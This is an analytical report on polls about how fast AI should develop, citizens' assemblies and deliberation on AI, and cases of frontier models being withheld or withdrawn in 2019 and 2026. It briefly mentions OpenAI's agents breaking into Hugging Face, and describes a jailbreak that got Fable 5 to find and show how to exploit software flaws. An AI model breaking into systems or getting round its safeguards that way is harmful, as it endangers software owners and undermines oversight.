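Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European policy experts about the same problem in mid-2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements as well as shared views. Of the 203 people they invited from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry, 29 took part, with 22 in the first round and 19 in the second.

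In the first round, 81% of respondents (about 18 people) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The rest were neutral. Only two respondents in that round came from industry, and people who work on AI policy may be more inclined than others to see gaps in it. The result is useful as a record of specialists' fears, but it doesn't measure how far behind governments are.

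The experts' comments varied more than their scores. One observed that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed. Another disagreed that law always lags behind technology, arguing that the GDPR and the AI Act do not depend on a particular technology and that regulation exists to state the values new technologies must respect. The panel was also divided on whether the Act's approach would remain suitable as general-purpose models improved, with 34% considering this likely, 24% unlikely and 43% neutral.

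Respondents agreed more about remedies. In the second round, 84% said that giving authorities enough resources for enforcement was important for keeping the rules up to date, and 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Most also wanted citizens to have a larger role in governing AI, but considered this less likely. When they had to rank their priorities, they put citizen participation last.

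## Opinion surveys on the pace of AI

The European panel that expected AI to outpace governments consisted of a few dozen specialists. During 2026, pollsters in North America and Europe asked more than 25,000 members of the public whether AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Most Americans say it is moving too fast. Support for action by companies or governments depends a good deal on how pollsters ask about it.

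### The main polls of 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national American polls. The table below adds a larger American poll by the Pew Research Center, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), and two September polls that reached other countries. Sonntagsblatt's *Große Mehrheit der Deutschen für KI-Entwicklungspause* (2026) reports the first, a German poll by YouGov. The research firm Public First ran the second in six countries for the news outlet Politico, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes its main question.

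| Pollster and dates (2026) | Who answered | Question in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 US voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov for SZ Dossier, 11–14 September | 2,161 German voters | Pause if experts seriously doubt that the risks can be controlled? | 64% yes, 20% no, 17% don't know |
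| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause because AI is good enough now, or continue for the benefits? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults | Should companies stop or slow powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |
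| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 US voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Pew in February and AP-NORC in September found majorities of almost the same size who thought AI was moving too fast. Between the two surveys, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slower pace. Most Americans therefore already held this view before that summer's incidents.

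Party loyalty may have started to affect the answers. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October, after President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, the figures were 82% and 59%, widening the gap from 5 points to 23. The October poll, unlike the June one, covered only registered voters, but a shift that large still suggests that some people were taking their party's side.

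### Wording and trade-offs

CBS News and Quinnipiac polled American adults within nine days of each other, but 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop AI development in the CBS poll and 77% did in the Quinnipiac poll. Each poll's margin of sampling error is about three points, so chance alone cannot explain the gap. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", so anyone who preferred the current pace had to choose it over a safety check. CBS gave no reason for slowing down. The two pollsters may also have reached somewhat different people, so wording may not account for all 22 points.

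In YouGov's poll, 64% of German voters supported a pause, while Public First found 45% support among German adults that same week. YouGov asked people to suppose that experts had serious doubts about controlling the risks, which many respondents may have taken as a good reason to stop. Public First instead set the risks against the "significant benefits" of continuing.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. A sponsor's interests can shape a poll's questions, but other pollsters got similar results when their questions made a pause depend on safety, so that condition may have affected the answers more than the sponsor did.

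Fears about jobs also change how much regulation people want. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey in 11 countries in spring 2024 that presented different scenarios for AI's effect on employment. Support for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI created new jobs as well. The scenario affected answers across the political spectrum. People who want strict rules may therefore be objecting to how companies share the gains, which slower AI development would not necessarily fix.

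Opponents of a slowdown most often raise competition with China as the trade-off. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when 1,001 voters were made to choose in a December 2025 poll, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers the September poll in the table, reports that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China. Many of the same people must also have wanted American companies to slow down. They might hope that China would slow down too, but the pollsters did not ask what they would give up if it refused.

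Magyar Nemzet's *Ennyien rettegnek attól, hogy a mesterséges intelligencia elpusztítja az emberiséget* (2026) reports that 53% of Canadians and Britons told Public First they would accept their country lagging in AI if that made the technology safe. They have less to lose than Americans by falling behind, because neither country leads the field. According to the Ukrainian-language outlet Irtafax, 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Yet almost half of Trump's voters said the US should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

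### Who should decide

Americans distrust most of the institutions that could set the pace of AI development. Pew found that 67% have little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten are not confident that companies will develop it responsibly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% named the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

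Most people still want the government to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. In all 11 countries that Sacchi and Buzzelli studied, a majority wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. An independent regulator may appeal to people who want rules but do not trust politicians to write them.

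*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 American voters, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, commissioned the poll. Few people would side with billionaires in that comparison, and the result does not show whether the public should decide through Congress, a regulator or a referendum.

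The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. This is hard to reconcile with a Fox News poll in May, in which 77% called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People can call almost any problem urgent when a pollster asks about it alone. The ranking is more useful to a politician deciding what to spend time on, because voters had to weigh AI against other issues.

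### Other parts of the world

Most of these polls come from rich Western countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, warns against applying its mainly North American and European findings elsewhere. The polling company Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This does not contradict the Western polls, because people can feel positive about AI and still want it to develop more slowly. But it is a reason not to claim that people worldwide want a slowdown.

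Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults became more sceptical on several measures.

### AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers found them much more divided than the public about how fast AI should progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the survey, conducted in late 2023, about 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

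American voters answered very differently that year. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports an August 2023 poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions differed, and the researchers came from many countries, but those differences don't easily explain a 30-point gap in support for going faster.

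Depending on the wording, 38–51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad, so ignorance of the dangers does not seem to explain their answers about the pace of AI. They may have expected larger benefits than the public did, or had more faith in technical solutions. Their careers also depend on the field. Only about 15% of those Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the survey predates the events of 2026, so researchers' views may have changed since.

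A 2024 Pew survey found a similar difference in optimism between AI experts and the public, but little difference in their attitudes to regulation. Among 1,013 AI experts in the United States, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

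### Why a signed statement is not a survey

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement on AI's economic effects, summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They want more research into these effects, and new policies and institutions to ensure that AI complements people's abilities.

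The organisers of a statement publish only the names of people who agree with it, whereas a pollster samples a defined group and also counts those who disagree. A list of 200 names would look the same whether the organisers had approached 250 people or 5,000. Some of those who did not sign may have disagreed, while others may have disliked a phrase or never opened the email.

The signatories also have different interests and reasons. They include Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, also titled *We Must Act Now* (2026). Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, signed because he wants to redirect AI to benefit workers, whereas the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, another organiser, sees in it "the greatest opportunities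 of our era".

The statement shows that many distinguished economists take very rapid change seriously, but not what share of economists agree with them. The signatories ask governments to prepare for AI, so their 200 signatures cannot be counted as support for slowing it down. Open letters from laboratory employees also don't show what share of their colleagues agree, although the signatories may know things that outsiders do not.

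### Elections and data-centre ballots

People may think harder about a vote than about a pollster's question, because a vote has consequences. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. During the campaign they had attacked the Trump administration's resistance to regulating AI. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

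But a vote for a candidate combines views on many subjects, and AI was a low priority for most voters. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Bores lost his bid for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him one of its main targets. Neither his defeat nor the Democrats' victory proves that voters wanted AI development to speed up or slow down.

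Local ballots on data centres are about a narrower question and can stop construction. YouGov's poll in late May and early June suggests that developers would lose many of these votes, since 60% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Fewer people, 48%, thought new data centres were bad for the country, so some of the opposition is about living near one. Residents may worry about noise, power bills or land. A person could vote against a data centre and still want better AI models as soon as possible, and the company might build in the next county instead. If enough places refused, AI companies would have less compute, but that would be a side effect of decisions about land and electricity.

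### Whether opinions would survive discussion

Many people answer these questions with little experience of AI. Half of American adults told Pew that they do not use chatbots, and a third of Public First's respondents had never or very rarely used AI software. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Magyar Nemzet, argues that fear has so far outpaced real experience. But more experience might not produce better-informed opinions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which reports a survey of 5,154 American adults, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

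Beliefs about which country leads in AI could also affect how fast people want it to develop. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, 12% thought the US was ahead, and a third were not sure. However, American companies have the strongest public models. Someone who learned that the US was ahead might become more willing to slow down, or more anxious to protect the lead.

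Answers about the worst risks depend especially heavily on how the question is worded. In the six countries Public First surveyed, 55–65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. When YouGov asked Americans whether everyone would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. These answers are compatible, since a person can see a moderate risk without believing that death is certain, but a newspaper could cite the first result to describe the public as terrified or the second to describe it as calm.

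Most polls also use "slow down" without specifying which systems it would apply to, how long it would last, who would enforce it, or what would happen if another country carried on. People who agree that AI should slow down might disagree about every actual proposal. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland dealt with part of this problem by giving respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy before they answered. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, however, they did not have to explain their reasons to anyone or hear from people who disagreed.

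## Experiments in public deliberation about AI

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report a view. Pollsters mostly record what people think before hearing much about a subject, while organisers of mini-publics hope to find out what the wider public would think if it had time to study the question. Companies, universities and governments have tried several mini-publics on AI since 2023. If the method works and is fast enough, a government could consult the public properly without falling years behind the technology.

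### How a mini-public works

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI policy at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they were chosen. The organisers sent an invitation and a short questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to attend all four days. The organisers picked 40 of them in a weighted lottery, which adjusts each volunteer's chances so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and political views.

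The weighted lottery reduced the share of graduates from 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the final group. But it could correct only for what the organisers measured, and fewer than 3% of the people they wrote to had volunteered. The organisers suspect that some people did not answer the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little about AI.

On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from an EPFL professor and met two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and voted on which issues mattered most. Over the second weekend, they reduced eight groups of issues to five, and small groups drafted proposals for each. The whole assembly then debated and edited the drafts, voting where members disagreed. EPFL published the 20 final proposals in February 2026.

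Participants in a deliberative poll answer a survey, read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. They do not draft anything. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions, so researchers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

### What the Swiss assembly asked for

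The Swiss members chose their own issues, so they were free to ask for a slowdown. They wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but none of their 20 proposals would slow it down. They wanted politicians to act faster instead. Their proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical standards, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

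The host, EPFL, may have influenced the members. It does AI research, one of its professors gave the main introduction, and one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities. Members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but they would have found it hard to notice if any arguments had been left out. On average, they also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

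### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta has run larger exercises with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in deliberative polls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups.

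One of the 38 proposals would have let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average support for it fell from 5.11 to 4.15 out of 10. Support also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, which leaves about 0.6 points that the discussion might explain. The comparison is imperfect because only 39% of the people invited to the discussions turned up, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants may have been unusually keen.

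The forum probably attracted people with more interest in AI than the average American, although Chang and colleagues call their samples highly representative. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, well above the share of generative AI users that Bick, Blandin and Deming found among American adults ten months later. Weighting the results by age, sex and education would not fully correct for this. The bias may have had little effect on these questions, since users and non-users generally held similar views. After the forum, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose to 71%. The company behind the forum makes a chatbot and could benefit from that increase.

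In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that participants were more positive about AI afterward but also wanted more control over it. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38% to 47%.

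Some of the changes are smaller than they look. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%, but the average score barely moved. Many people who had been unsure took a side, some for and some against.

Results like these also go out of date. Before discussion, 50% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive effect on their lives, compared with 38% in 2025. The participants were different each year, but a company that still relied on the 2023 forum would miss the change in public mood since then.

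Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another forum that month, which six companies joined, including Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The forum's 503 participants in the United States and India were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of them doing medical and financial ones. They became more open to agents doing those tasks if, for example, a person had to approve the final step.

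Meta picked the countries for the 2023 forum, and the proposals in all these exercises rested on the assumption that companies would build the products. Participants could ask for a more polite chatbot or for glasses that better protected privacy, but organizers did not ask them whether development should slow down. This seriously limits the forums' value as evidence that the public consents to the pace of AI.

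It is also unclear what the companies did with the answers, and the public has no way to check whether the forums influenced their internal decisions. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the 2023 forum as a complement to expert advice. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the later findings but does not name a product or policy that changed because of them. An executive at Cohere, another of the six companies, said the results underscored the importance of work the company was already doing.

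### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic has used public input to train a model. It trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles for how they should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could supply those principles. About 1,000 Americans took part in 2023. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers collected proposed rules and votes on them, used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote the selected rules by hand, and trained a model on the result.

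The political theorist Landemore says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the public's model gave less biased answers than the standard one in some areas. But participants voted on statements without having to discuss them, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to a mini-public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also objects that it was a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern the model for everyone. Some consultation software tries to avoid this problem. Weyl, Evans and White explain in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that Pol.is, which activists and officials in Taiwan have used, sorts people into groups by how they vote and looks for "bridging statements" that win support across those groups.

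The experiment did not become Anthropic's normal practice. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote it, with advice from outside experts and the model itself but not from the public. She designs citizens' assemblies and wants companies to hold more of them, so she is not a neutral judge, but the two documents do differ in whether the public was consulted.

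### Using AI to speed up the discussion

Deliberation is slow partly because people have to take turns speaking, and someone has to draw on what they said to write a text that most of them can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained an AI system to write such texts and called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

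Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

The experiments had 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by a human mediator 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the researchers got similar results with a sample chosen to represent the British population.

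The 56% preference for the AI's drafts over the human mediators' is a modest lead, and the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Members exchanged written text through the system instead of talking to each other. The questions were about British politics and needed little briefing, whereas an assembly on frontier AI would need time to learn the subject. The experiment shows that AI can draft an acceptable compromise quickly, which would save time at one stage of the process.

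Stanford's forums instead automate moderation. Software runs the speaking queue, prompts quiet people and intervenes when someone is rude, so hundreds of small groups can meet at once without a trained facilitator in each. In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, 56.5% of participants also put questions to a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials.

If AI runs public discussions about AI, a bias in the software would affect every group, whereas a biased human facilitator can distort only one. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries, and Landemore reports that some models were more secular or individualist than any society in it. If such a model summarised the world's opinions, it could skew the summary in that direction without readers noticing. The Swiss assembly avoided this problem by working without AI.

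Faster deliberation can also mean less human contact. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes an online trial about social care in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered an opening question, and 41 of them then met in three online sessions. For part of the time they could only hear each other, and several said they would have preferred to see the people they were talking to. The whole trial, which also involves a second council, has a budget of €1 million, so cost is unlikely to stop a national government or a large AI company from consulting people in this way.

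Landemore wants to combine fast and slow methods. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI. This would produce a draft within months, so that one would exist if time ran out. Fewer people would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, citizens' assemblies around the world, with referendums where possible, would confirm or replace it.

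The first stage, a very large survey, is technically possible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. However, Claude users are not representative of the world's population, and an interview with an AI does not expose participants to other people's objections, so deliberation would come later.

### AI systems that stand in for citizens

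A more radical idea is to let AI systems deliberate on people's behalf. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) imagines a powerful company whose AI obtains permits for a large construction project before the residents it will displace can respond. Elections and public hearings would be too slow to help them. AI representatives that understood the residents' values could instead negotiate limits on the project as it developed, and record their reasons for people to inspect.

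These representatives would need to know more than how people vote. In one method, moral graph elicitation, an AI interviewer first asks people what they pay attention to when they make a hard choice. Asked how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, someone might begin with a slogan and end up caring about whether she can talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge which value would be wiser to follow in that situation, and software combines their judgements into a map. In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

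That test measured whether people accepted a set of values, not whether an AI could apply those values to a new case the way they would want. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that an agent guessing from people's past preferences lacks accountability, and that their own approach is still mostly theoretical. Stanford's surveys show that people change their minds when they hear new arguments, so a model of what they thought last year may misrepresent them. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace real participation with an algorithm's version of what citizens would say.

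### From commission to government reply

No government has yet commissioned a national citizens' assembly on AI and responded on a timetable that could serve as a benchmark. The best-known comparison is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot proposed ways to cut emissions. The table compares it with an Australian Senate committee's inquiry into AI, using dates from the Australian Government (2026). The inquiry used ordinary parliamentary methods rather than a citizens' assembly.

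| Stage | French climate convention | Australian Senate inquiry on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | April 2019 | March 2024 |
| Final report | June 2020 | November 2024 |
| Government reply | June 2020 | April 2026 |
| Months from commission to reply | 14 | 24 |

The French convention took 14 months, including delays caused by strikes and the pandemic. That is about the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6, and long enough for five or six releases at Anthropic's recent pace. The law that followed took another 14 months, bringing the total to 28.

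Very little of the time these processes take is spent on discussion. The Swiss members met for four days and waited three months for the report. Meta's 2023 forum took a weekend, and the analysis came out about six months later. In Australia, the government took twice as long to reply as the committee took to investigate. Better software could shorten the discussion and the analysis, but not the wait for a government's reply.

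Some of the delay is avoidable. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly on AI, which would not have to be set up again for each question. If such an assembly met for two weekends a fortnight apart, published its report three months later, as the Swiss did, and received a reply within a month, the process would take between four and five months. That is a third of the time the French process took, but Anthropic could still release two models in that time.

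A slow assembly can also be useful if it decides things in advance. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. They are better at judging how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. An assembly could, for example, spend a year deciding what evidence of danger would justify blocking a model, and regulators could then apply its answer within days. This works only for dangers people can foresee, and the Collingridge dilemma holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development.

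### Who has to act on the result

Governments ask for the public's views more readily than they promise to act on them. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries took part in a three-month panel on democracy that included AI among its topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would inform its work. In Ireland, which has used citizens' assemblies for some of its most difficult questions, a parliamentary committee called for one on AI in December 2025, according to the broadcaster RTÉ. The committee repeated the call six months later, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

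*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to give citizens some power without a new law on how companies train their models. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions for AI models from a list of candidates, some of them supplied by AI laboratories. The federal government would buy only models that followed one of the three, so companies that refused would lose government contracts. The council would control how models behave, but not how fast companies build them.

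*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) goes further and proposes that a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and laboratories, help set the pace. Independence would protect the assembly from the kind of agenda-setting seen in Meta's forums, but no one would be obliged to carry out its decisions. Making those decisions binding would raise a different objection, because voters who disliked them could not remove members chosen by lottery, as they can remove legislators.

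## Case reports: models held back, withdrawn or delayed

Even the quickest citizens' assembly would need four or five months, so it could influence a model's release only if someone held the model back for that long. Developers and the US government have restricted, withdrawn or delayed frontier models several times, mostly in 2026 and mostly for a few weeks.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions. GPT-2 could add several paragraphs to a piece of writing, and OpenAI worried that people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Nobody had yet misused the model, so OpenAI based this forecast on how fluent the text was. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

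Releasing the model in stages made sense because OpenAI was publishing the weights and could not recall them later. Between stages, it looked for signs of misuse while outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the model's text and how well software could detect it. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which may have been because the caution worked or because the danger was small all along.

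The delay did OpenAI little harm, since it was not yet selling its models, but outside researchers had to wait to examine the full version. Withholding the model also worked only as long as nobody else released a similar one. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Researchers argued publicly about whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but the company made every decision itself.

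### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had firmer evidence of danger when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios reports that the model could find and exploit security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government instead of the public, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

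Anthropic restricted who could use the model but did not stop building more capable ones. In February it had withdrawn a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also held private talks with federal officials, who were preparing an order on frontier models. The public took part in neither the safeguards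 work nor the talks. The amount of revenue Anthropic gave up by waiting is not known.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. A letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

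The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company tested several older and weaker models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

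Officials describe the export controls as a last resort. One told Politico anonymously that the White House had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. In private negotiations with the government, the company agreed to coordinate on future models and to report malicious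 activity.

Customers bore much of the burden. One with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the argument is serious. The department had long held that using software remotely does not count as an export, and a bill in Congress would give it the power it was now claiming.

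People in other countries also lost access, though they had no vote in American elections. At a summit that month, President Macron of France warned that such a cutoff would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the AI companies, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* that the British government later began to assess what losing American models would cost.

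### Early access for the government

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an order calling for a voluntary framework. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to let developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before they planned to share them with other trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the partners may have a model for some time before the public does.

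The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also gives no reason why 30 days would be enough. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

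Most of what the public knows about the finished framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

A company's own employees would have limited access to a model while the government reviewed it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use. The limit could slow a laboratory that wanted to use a new model for its own research. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and by then employees may already have used them for months.

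### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the framework was ready. Two White House offices asked the company to restrict the launch to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

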